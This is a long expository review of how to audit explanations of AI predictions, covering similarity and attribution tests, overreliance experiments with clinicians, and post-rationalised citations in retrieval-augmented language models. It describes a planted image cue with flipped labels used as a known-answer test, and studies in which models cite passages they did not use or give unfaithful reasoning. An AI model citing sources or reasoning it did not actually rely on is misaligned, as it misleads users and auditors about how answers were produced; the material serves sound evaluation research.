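Hanawa and colleagues propose a test that needs no reference values from other models. The auditor makes an untrained copy of the predictor, with random weights. The auditor then ranks all the training cases by relevance to each test case, once with the real predictor and once with the copy, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 0 means the ranking depends on what the predictor learned, while a correlation near 1 means almost any network would have produced the same examples.

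A separate similarity model always fails the randomisation test because its ranking does not depend on the predictor. Randomising the predictor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correlation between the rankings before and after is exactly 1. Hanawa and colleagues got the same result when they compared raw inputs, such as pixel brightness, without using the model.

A label filter can hide this failure. The random copy also predicts labels, and an untrained two-class network often gives nearly every image the same one. Suppose its label differs from the real predictor's for half of the patients. For those patients, the filter switches from pneumonia images to normal ones, so the screen shows a different example. The examples change only because the label does, but an auditor who sees half of them change might conclude that they depend on the predictor.

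The correlation can be just as misleading. Say that half of the archive is pneumonia and half is normal, and that the system ranks every image with the predicted label ahead of the rest. If the random copy predicts the same label, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1. If it predicts the other label, the two halves trade places, so each of the $n$ images moves by $d = n/2$ positions. The formula for rank correlation then gives

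$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} \approx 1 - \frac{6\,n\,(n/2)^2}{n^3} = -0.5$$

The average over the patients is 0.25. Hanawa and colleagues measured 0.24 for cosine similarity in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and cosine similarity passed their test. The similarity model would therefore appear to depend on the predictor about as much as the predictor's own representation does.

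The auditor can correct this by making both searches use the real predictor's label, or by turning the filter off and ranking the whole archive. The similarity model's correlation then returns to 1.

This test is easy to pass. The joint model in the simulation with invented insects chose examples by tail and texture, which had little to do with the label, but it would almost certainly pass because random weights would completely rearrange its neighbours. Intermediate values are also hard to interpret, because even a random layer tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This probably explains why an untrained network shared more neighbours with the public models than expected by chance.

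### Tests of class and subclass

Hanawa and colleagues add two tests of whether an example would make sense to a user. One of them, the identical-class test, requires the top-ranked training case to have the predicted label. The search must include training cases with other labels, because otherwise every measure would score 100%.

The identical-subclass test requires a closer match. The researchers took a dataset with several classes, such as cats, frogs and aeroplanes, and randomly merged the classes into two groups, A and B. They trained a model to predict only the group and, for correct predictions, checked whether the top-ranked example for a cat was another cat. A hospital could run a similar test by training a copy of its predictor to predict only "normal" or "abnormal", then checking whether the examples for patients with pneumonia are other patients with pneumonia.

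The table gives results across six collections of images, texts and tabular data. The first column shows the highest correlation for any dataset and model in the randomisation test, and the other columns show average success rates.

| Measure | Highest correlation with random copy | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 1.00 | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.62 | 88.0% | 63.1% |
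| Distance across all hidden layers | 0.79 | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.04 | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.06 | 37.2% | 30.9% |

Hanawa and colleagues judged that the last hidden layer passed the randomisation test and that the combination of all layers failed it. Where they drew the line is debatable, because the last layer reached 0.62 on one small dataset.

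The cosine similarity of gradients did best throughout, but its 99.6% score is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient for the new case already contains the predicted label. One of the models tested classified photographs with an accuracy of only 35%, yet the example that the gradient measure ranked highest had the predicted label for almost every test image, including the two-thirds that the model misclassified.

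Hanawa and colleagues describe the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, and an auditor shouldn't treat passing them as evidence of faithfulness. A good similarity model could easily score higher on the subclass test than the predictor's own neighbours, because it is designed to place cats near other cats.

### Checking the wrong predictions separately

An auditor may also want to know whether the neighbours' labels match the prediction even when it is wrong. This test requires past cases with known outcomes. For each one, the auditor turns off the label filter, finds the nearest stored case and records whether its label matches the prediction.

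Suppose a predictor is right for 900 patients and wrong for 100. The unfiltered neighbours support it on 95% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. Overall agreement is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 900 + 0.30 \times 100}{1000} = \frac{855 + 30}{1000} = 88.5\%$$

For 70 of the 100 mistakes, the nearest case contradicts the predictor, even though the system's examples seem to track its predictions closely. When the label filter is on, the system skips that case and looks further away for one that agrees. Those 70 patients therefore get an example that supports a wrong prediction and that the search alone would not have put first.

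A different search could reach the same total in another way.

| Search | Supports right predictions | Supports wrong predictions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 855 of 900 (95%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 88.5% |
| Second system | 792 of 900 (88%) | 93 of 100 (93%) | 88.5% |
| A search that always finds the true diagnosis | 900 of 900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 90% |

The last row shows why the overall figure is nearly useless. A search that ignored the predictor and always returned a patient with the correct diagnosis would match the predictor's diagnosis 90% of the time, because the predictor is right 90% of the time. This misleading score rises with the predictor's accuracy.

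The first system's neighbours mostly match the patient's true condition, as one might expect from a good similarity model. They could be useful as a second opinion, since they don't match the prediction for 115 patients, and the predictor is wrong about 70 of those. But they don't explain the predictor's mistakes. The second system's neighbours match the prediction even when it is wrong, as an explanation should.

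If neighbours from the predictor's own last layer behave like the first system's, the auditor should suspect a stale index or a setup mistake. It also helps to run the predictor on the retrieved cases, because its output for some training images may differ from their labels. Such a neighbour's label can contradict the prediction even though the predictor classifies both patients the same way.

The main practical obstacle is that there are too few errors to test. Liu and colleagues' predictor got about 17 of its 633 test X-rays wrong. If the neighbours supported five of those 17 wrong predictions, the true rate of support for wrong predictions could plausibly be from 10% to 56%. If they supported 30 out of 100, the range would be 21% to 40%. An auditor will usually have to collect errors from months of records, and should separate missed pneumonias from false alarms if there are enough of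 each.

Results from one hospital may not hold at another. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that their measures of faithfulness depend on the cases a system is used on, so each new setting may need a new assessment.

They also show that some explanations can't be checked by comparing outcomes, because hardly any two cases receive the same explanation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether patients with the same example also get the same prediction. If 1,000 patients each get one of 1,900 stored images, with every image equally likely, about 260 pairs of patients will share an example, which is enough for a rough answer. With a million images, there would probably be at most one such pair.

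### Removing the examples and retraining

Some teams make the stronger claim that the predictor gave its answer because it learned from the cases on the screen. Testing this means changing the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual method, a brittleness test, in which researchers remove the top-ranked training cases, retrain the model and check whether its prediction becomes wrong.

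Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, followed this procedure on two image datasets and one text dataset. They trained a model and picked up to 100 test cases that it classified correctly. For each test case, they removed the highest-ranked training cases, retrained from scratch and recorded whether the prediction was now wrong. They then repeated this, removing more training cases each time. They removed only training cases from the test case's class, because some measures favour that class and would otherwise have an advantage.

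Retraining is slow. At five minutes a run, 100 patients and five set sizes would take about 42 hours, even with only one run per setting. One run isn't enough, because a prediction might change even if the missing cases were irrelevant. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that retraining on identical data generally gives a different model, and *f-INE* (2025) found that the loss on individual cases varies considerably from run to run.

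The auditor needs a comparison with random removals. Suppose that 14 of 100 predictions change after retraining without the 20 nearest neighbours, and 11 change after retraining without 20 random images of the same class. The neighbours then account for only about three of the changes, a difference that could easily be noise. The choice of cases to remove may also be unstable. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), small changes in the training data can substantially alter which cases rank as most influential.

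An example can fail this test and still be faithful in the more modest sense. When many training images show a chest drain, removing a few and retraining changes the prediction little, but the nearest of those images still correctly shows that the predictor represents its patient and the current one similarly. The auditor can reasonably skip retraining unless a team claims that particular cases caused the prediction.

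### Planting a cue with a known answer

Tailor and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew in advance which training images were responsible for a prediction. They added a small pattern to the corner of 50 training images from each of ten classes and gave those images the wrong label. Cats with the pattern, for example, were labelled "deer". The network learned to associate the pattern with the wrong labels almost perfectly. When it then labelled a new image of a cat with the pattern as "deer", the 50 altered cat images were responsible.

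Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer found 98.5% of the responsible images among its top 50. TRAK, a method that estimates influence from compressed gradients, found 0.9%, and an approximate influence function found 5.8%. Random selection found 1.1%.

A hospital could do the same with a copy of its predictor by adding a small mark to some of the training X-rays and changing their labels. If the system's examples for a marked patient don't carry the mark, they don't show the reason for the prediction. A similarity model trained on human comparisons would probably ignore such a mark, as people would. The test can reveal a poor retrieval method, but it can't show which cues the hospital's real predictor has learned.

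### How far to trust a faithfulness score

TRAK did badly with the planted pattern, but it was the strongest established method in the removal test on the same images and type of network. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could recommend either TRAK or the last hidden layer, depending on which one they ran.

Such reversals also occur with explanations that highlight parts of an input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the highlighted part and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while another deletes that part and checks whether the prediction weakens. For example, an X-ray might show two chest drains, either of which is enough to make the predictor output "collapsed lung", and an explanation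 might highlight only one of them. That explanation passes the first test but fails the second, because the other drain remains.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is mistaken. A highlighted region could be sufficient for the prediction or necessary for it, and the explanation doesn't show which. They conclude that an auditor has to justify three choices: which claim to test, which comparisons bear on it and how to combine the results. Their analysis doesn't cover retrieved cases, but the same choices arise there. For example, averaging over right and wrong predictions is one way to combine results, and it produced the misleading 88.5%.

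The setting sometimes helps to decide whether an explanation must reflect how a decision was made. When a US lender refuses credit, the rules require the reasons it gives to describe factors that it actually considered or scored. A plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would not meet this requirement.

Even when the claim is clear, the score may not work. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures of whether a language model's written explanation reflects its reasoning. They edited a model's knowledge in two ways that led to the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version answers no because she is a researcher, and the other answers no because she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other, so a good measure should score the matching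 explanation higher.

Only one measure, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, ranked the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one more than half of the time on all four tasks with both language models. Even that measure did so only 51% to 61% of the time, and it was significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight combinations of task and model. On one task, a measure that cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes ranked the faithful explanation higher 75% of the time with one model and 42% with the other. Measures that gave only a yes or no did especially badly, probably because they often gave the same answer for both explanations, which counted as a failure.

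*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares a faithfulness score with human labels and reports that it ranked faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning only 35% of the time, less often than chance. The score rewards reasoning whose removal changes the answer, but a model that has solved a problem can often recover the answer when some steps are missing. The ranking was clearly reversed for correct answers and close to chance for wrong ones.

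Both studies concern text written by language models, and scores for retrieved cases may be more reliable. An auditor can check a score by building two test systems around the same predictor, one that retrieves examples using the predictor's last hidden layer and one that uses an unrelated encoder. A reliable score should favour the first system for every patient. Distance in the predictor's own representation would do so automatically, so passing the test would not be evidence that it is reliable. If both systems retrieve only examples whose label matches the prediction, a score based on label agreement would fail the test, because both systems would score 100% for every patient.

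## Measuring whether the examples make people accept wrong predictions

Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction. A radiologist may do this even when the example beside the prediction comes straight from the predictor. The tests so far can't detect overreliance because they compare models and archives without asking anyone to make a decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. It divides the remedies into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, as neutral selection does. Others help people understand the system and its reliability, as a faithful example is supposed to do.

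Many studies report only how accurate people were with the system's help, and accuracy can hide overreliance. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, $A_R$ the share of right predictions that people accept, and $A_W$ the share of wrong ones. When there are only two labels,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,A_R + (1-p)(1-A_W)$$

Suppose a predictor is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. Without examples, radiologists accept 90% of its right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones, so they diagnose 870 patients correctly. With examples, they accept 95% and 60%, and diagnose 895 correctly. The examples prevent 25 mistakes overall, but the radiologists now accept 60 wrong predictions instead of 40. Researchers can detect this only if their study includes wrong predictions and reports $A_W$ separately.

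### Mistakes beside the predictor's own examples

The most direct evidence on how examples affect people's judgements of mistakes comes from two experiments with handwritten digits in *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020). People rated how much they agreed that a network had labelled digits correctly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the conditions showed three training images beside each label, which a twin system had found using the predictor's own weighted features. The other conditions showed three unrelated digits with their labels.

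| Average rating of correctness | Unrelated digits | Predictor's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment (165 people) | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment (184 people) | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Right labels, first experiment | 4.67 | 4.73 |

The examples made people rate wrong labels as more correct but had no reliable effect on their ratings of right labels. The differences for wrong labels were roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier experiment by the same group found the same pattern.

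The people in these experiments still knew that the labels were wrong, since average ratings stayed below 2. In one case, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the examples were training zeros that looked like sixes. A viewer might give a slightly higher rating because the mistake now seems understandable, without being any more likely to act on the wrong label. Also, only the people who saw real examples were told that the network had learned from digits labelled by people, which could explain some of the difference in ratings.

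Still, the result suggests that faithful retrieval is not enough to prevent overreliance. These examples reflected, at least approximately, what the predictor had relied on, and they still made its mistakes look better. A trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect, because trust in the system fell as people saw more errors but didn't depend on whether they saw examples.

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. Each label again came with three examples from a twin system, and 43% of the labels were wrong. Leaving out neutral ratings, people recognised 77% of the wrong labels on familiar digits but only 43% of those on Kannada digits, so they accepted more than half of the mistakes in the unfamiliar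 script. On average, they rated the examples shown with those mistakes 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness.

The study can't show whether the examples helped or hurt, because every participant saw them and unfamiliar digits are hard to check with or without help. It does show that helpfulness ratings are a poor safeguard against accepting wrong predictions. It also suggests that results from people who can easily spot a mistake may not apply to people who can't, such as crowdworkers judging X-rays.

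Kenny and colleagues tested their highlighted regions on 163 people, using photographs that a network had misclassified. Each person saw 12 mistakes with a plain example and 12 with an example that had boxes marking the matching parts. Two groups saw the boxes on opposite halves of the photographs. All the examples came from the predictor. For four ambiguous photographs in one half, the boxes raised the average rating of the wrong label from 2.83 to 3.04. This is weak evidence, because the researchers identified the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test. They also report a difference between 1.77 and 1.93, but it is between two different sets of photographs that both had boxes, so the highlighting can't explain it.

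Viewers who gave a higher rating weren't always mistaken. For example, the network labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the box drew attention to a lemon that was there. A comparable case in medicine would be a patient with two conditions whose record lists only one. An experiment on overreliance needs cases in which the predicted label is clearly wrong, or it will count reasonable answers as errors.

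### Clinicians and examples

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues tested 121 telehealth providers on photographs of sore throats. The researchers had no trained model. They wrote the predictions themselves and picked the examples by hand, so the examples couldn't reflect how a model had reached its answer.

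Each screen with examples showed two throats that resembled the patient's and had the predicted diagnosis, and two with the opposite diagnosis. The researchers did not require the second pair to resemble the patient's throat, and they reused the same images for different patients. This is close to persuasive selection, since only the predicted diagnosis gets a good match.

Providers who saw examples agreed with the prediction 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw bar charts of the features behind it. A third group saw figures on the system's accuracy and agreed 69% of the time, which was not significantly different from the group with examples. But every prediction in the study was right, and providers might have agreed just as often with wrong ones.

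All three groups recognised about 60% of the strep infections, so the gain came from patients without strep. Providers with examples judged these patients correctly 90% of the time, compared with 65% for those with bar charts. Each provider judged only two such patients with the AI's help, so the advantage of examples is based on very few images.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger study that used a real predictor and that predictor's own representation. The predictor was a network that sorted skin lesions into seven diagnoses. For each new lesion, the system used the network's features to find the four most similar stored images from every diagnosis, and it showed all 28 without a predicted label. The 302 participants, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed each lesion first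 alone and then with one kind of support.

The similar images did not improve accuracy. When participants instead saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images and 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the study went on. Twenty-eight small pictures on a phone may be too many. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of format, because participants could read the network's top diagnosis directly from the probabilities but had to infer it from the images.

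Tschandl and colleagues tested wrong advice, but they showed it only as probabilities, without examples. They rearranged the network's output so that a random wrong diagnosis came first, and showed it to 155 participants. The median effect went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points with the normal output to a loss of 6.3 points. Participants at every level of experience were affected, including experts, so clinicians evidently do accept wrong advice.

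### Gains that come from accepting more predictions

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The classifier was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance.

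Some participants also saw two training reviews, the most similar genuine one and the most similar fake one. The classifier was a linear model that weighted word counts directly. A search for similar reviews using the same counts would have used the classifier's representation but not its weights.

| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
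| Predicted label and two examples | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6% |

Adding examples to the label raised accuracy by 7.8 points. Examples without the label gave no significant improvement over the review alone, so people don't seem to have learned much from reading the examples. They may just have accepted more predictions. The formula for accuracy shows how far that could go. If acceptance of right and wrong predictions rises by the same amount $\Delta$, accuracy changes by

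$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\Delta = (0.87 - 0.13)\,\Delta = 0.74\,\Delta$$

A rise of about 10.5 points in acceptance would produce the whole 7.8-point gain even if people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones. The study can't rule this out because, although people in the group with examples accepted right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, the difference was not statistically significant.

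Lai and Tan also included a condition that highlighted words at random. People followed the prediction 73.4% of the time with random highlighting and 78.7% with real highlighting, both significantly more often than with the label alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses the data and estimates that examples raised accuracy by 8 points and random highlighting by 7, with widely overlapping margins of error. Much of the benefit of examples could therefore come from having something extra on the screen. An experiment needs a group that sees irrelevant examples to measure how much of the benefit depends on the particular example.

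Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from an input and a prediction can't help a perfectly rational person who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. An example can help only because real people don't extract all the information from the X-ray. Whether it does help depends on how people behave, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

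### Persuasive wording

Researchers have recently studied text explanations more than examples, and have looked separately at whether people accept right and wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Three-quarters also saw an explanation by the same model, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

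No style of explanation significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the persuasive style was not significant, and the extreme style seems to have put some people off. When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result would explain why people relied more on the model without becoming more accurate.

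*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded people's own choice first and analyzed only the cases where the AI disagreed. Among people without AI experience who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but barely helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. People with AI experience switched less often after seeing text, but those who saw bar charts switched to wrong suggestions 59.0% of the time and to right ones 53.0% of the time.

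A likely reason is that people don't check the explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that users given long text explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. A radiologist might examine an old X-ray more critically than a paragraph, because it can be compared with the current one. But a picture with a confirmed diagnosis may also be harder to argue with than a sentence. We can't tell from the text studies which effect is stronger.

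### An experiment on the source of the examples

No study described here compares examples from the predictor's representation with examples from a separate similarity model, so none of them tests Liu and colleagues' warning about persuasion. In an experiment that did so for the chest X-ray system, four groups of participants would see the same patients and the same predictions:

| Group | Example shown beside the prediction |
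|---|---|
| No example | None |
| Random | A random training image with the predicted label |
| Own representation | The nearest training image with the predicted label in $e(h)$ |
| Separate representation | The nearest training image with the predicted label in $g$ |

Each participant would judge some patients with right predictions and some with wrong ones. The main outcome is $A_W$, the share of wrong predictions that participants accept, compared between the last two groups. The first two groups help to interpret the result. If both kinds of similar example lead people to accept more wrong predictions than a random image does, the resemblance itself is persuasive, wherever it comes from. If people accept fewer wrong predictions with the predictor's own neighbours than with no example, they are probably treating odd-looking matches as warnings, as in the chest-drain case.

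The experiment needs mistakes that the predictor really made. Creating wrong predictions by switching labels, as Tschandl and colleagues did with probabilities, would spoil this comparison. Suppose the predictor correctly calls a patient normal and the researcher changes the label to "pneumonia". The system then has to search the pneumonia images, all of which the predictor's representation places far from this patient. The nearest match in that representation would look artificially poor, while the similarity model might still find a good one.

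The 17 or so mistakes on Liu and colleagues' test images are too few for this measurement. A team could split all 3,166 images into five parts and train five predictors, each on four of the parts. Testing each predictor on the part it hadn't seen would produce about 85 mistakes. For each patient, the examples in the third group must come from the predictor that made the mistake. A radiologist should review these cases and remove any in which the predicted label is defensible.

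All three groups with examples should see the same caption, such as "A past patient diagnosed with pneumonia", which is true whatever the source. A caption about what the predictor found similar would be false for two of the groups, and the study could not separate the effect of the image from that of the caption. The two searches will sometimes return the same image. If that happens for 10% of patients, a 10-point difference among the other patients shrinks to 9 points overall. The team should report how often this overlap happens and keep those patients in the main analysis, since it would also occur in real use.

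Every patient in the new experiment should appear equally often in each group, because some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. Kenny and colleagues point out that if each half of their photographs had appeared with only one kind of explanation, boxes would always have seemed to raise ratings in one version of the study and to lower them in the other. This would have happened because one half contained more plausible mistakes.

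A session of 20 patients might include four wrong predictions, or 20%. The predictor's real error rate is about 3%, but at that rate most participants would see one mistake or none. People do adjust to the share of errors they see. Ford and colleagues found that the average rating of wrong labels was 1.23 when 3% of labels were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were. The higher share should affect the comparison between groups less than the acceptance rate itself, since all four groups see the same share of errors.

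Participants should not be told during the session whether their decisions were right. Marusich and colleagues gave this feedback after every decision, and people who get it can learn to distrust the predictor as they go. A radiologist usually finds out much later, if at all. Marusich and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating after each decision, which is worth copying because an example could leave the decision unchanged but make the person surer of a wrong answer.

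Some researchers would also ask participants for a diagnosis before showing the prediction, to see who changes their mind. The main comparison doesn't need this, because random assignment evenly distributes the people who would have made the same mistake without seeing the prediction. Asking first could also make participants defend their initial answer and accept fewer predictions than they would at work.

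### How many people the experiment needs

The required number depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong predictions with the predictor's own examples and 60% with examples from a similarity model. These are plausible starting values, since participants in Ford and Keane's study accepted 57% of the mistakes on Kannada digits. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of judgements per group is

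$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4\big]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the team should plan for about 390. Only judgements of wrong predictions count towards this number. If 390 people in each group judged one patient each, and the predictor was right 97% of the time, each group would produce about 12 judgements that count.

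The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they aren't when one person gives several. Some people accept nearly everything, so their fourth judgement adds little to the first three. If each person judges $m$ wrong predictions, the team has to multiply the total by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). The table uses $\rho = 0.2$, which is only a guess until a pilot study provides a better figure.

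| Wrong predictions per person | Judgements needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 4 | 624 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,092 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,872 | 94 |

Beyond a certain point, giving each person more patients does little to reduce the number of participants needed. Even with an unlimited number of wrong predictions per person, each group would need $390 \times 0.2 = 78$ people. Four wrong predictions in a session of 20 seems a sensible compromise, and the full experiment would then need 624 participants. Marusich and colleagues paid $5 for a session of 20 decisions plus practice. At that rate, paying the participants would cost $3,120.

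If everyone judged the same four mistakes, the result might depend on something peculiar to those four X-rays. Drawing each person's four at random from the 85 mistakes would give about seven judgements of each mistake in each group. The analysis should then allow for differences between patients as well as between the people judging the predictions.

Recruiting 624 radiologists is hardly realistic. A smaller study could drop the first two groups and show each radiologist both kinds of similar example, one kind in each half of the session. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes the effect of differences in how readily they accept predictions, so the study would need only $390 \times (1 - 0.2) = 312$ judgements of wrong predictions for each kind of example. If each radiologist judged 50 patients, ten of them with wrong predictions (five in each half), 63 radiologists would be enough.

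The drawback is that the first half can affect the second. A radiologist who has just seen several strange matches from the predictor's own representation may then distrust the predictor even when later examples look convincing. The team should randomise the order, report the first half separately, and avoid showing anyone the same patient twice.

These numbers are for detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 independent judgements per group, four times as many. If the study with 390 per group found no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval would still extend about 7 points in each direction, so the result would not justify telling a hospital that the source of the examples makes no difference.

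The team also needs to measure how often people accept right predictions, because examples that put people off wrong predictions may put them off right ones too. With 16 right predictions per person, the same $\rho$ and an acceptance rate of around 90%, the four-group experiment would measure a difference in acceptance of right predictions to within about 3 points. That margin is wide for a predictor as accurate as Liu and colleagues', which is right for 97.3% of patients. At that accuracy, a 1-point fall in acceptance of right predictions causes as many mistakes as a 36-point fall in acceptance of wrong ones prevents. An experiment large enough to detect overreliance could therefore still be too small to show which kind of example leads to fewer wrong diagnoses overall.

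## Checking sources cited by language models

A language model can cite a passage it did not use to produce its answer, just as a system can justify a prediction with an old X-ray it did not use. Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's system for the highest daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The system answers "4 grams [2]", and passage 2, from the hospital's guideline, gives the same figure. The pharmacist can confirm that the passage supports the answer, but can't see whether the model took the figure from the passage or from what it learned in training.

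If the hospital later lowers its limit to 3 grams, a model that relies on the passage will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep answering "4 grams" and cite the new guideline for it.

### Three ways to attach a source

Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds passages related to the question and the model receives them with the question. The model can base its answer on one of the passages and cite it, which is probably what users imagine. It can also answer from memory and then cite whichever passage seems to fit. An auditor can't tell which happened by reading the system's code, because the same model can do either and the displayed text may be identical.

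In a third arrangement, a separate search tool looks for support after the model has finished its answer. This arrangement is the closest equivalent of a separate similarity model. The Gemini app's "double-check response" feature, for example, highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classes such citations as unfaithful by design, including those from systems in which the model reads retrieved passages before answering but a second search supplies the citations.

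### Correct citations that are not faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, a citation must also be to a document that the model received and that causally affected the statement. A citation is post-rationalised if the model did not use the cited document to produce the answer.

In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One of its documents states this, and another mentions only Berlin's nightlife. If the model answered from memory, citing either document is post-rationalisation, but only the first citation is correct. Automatic checks usually compare the statement with the cited document, so they can catch the nightlife citation but not the first one.

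Some evidence suggests that a model can choose its citations partly separately from its answers. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, simple questions such as the capital of Uganda. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values switched the citation on or off. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, here Uganda. The model's internal representation of its answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying by 20% the parts of the network that favoured citing produced over 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

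### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to cite sources. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. Although a bare phrase gives no reason to cite a document, the model cited 57% of the altered documents that it had previously judged relevant but not cited. It also cited 55% of those it had already cited for something else and 12% of those chosen at random.

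These figures don't show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites} \mid \text{control})$$

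Researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. They took about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. For each question, every model received the same five passages and the same instruction to end each sentence with exactly one citation.

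In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still there.

The control matters most for passages that the model has already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the original model cited 79% to 90% of these passages after planting. But it had cited all of them before planting, so the attributable rate was negative, from −21 to −10 percentage points. For passages taken from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2%.

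The study's main measure uses passages that the model received but did not cite for the sentence being checked. The control rate for this measure is necessarily zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model's settings make its output deterministic. The table gives the attributable rates.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
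| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one in seven of the original model's citations was unfaithful on the Wikipedia datasets. That rate fits NQ and HAGRID, but over all three Wikipedia datasets the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases, or about one in eight.

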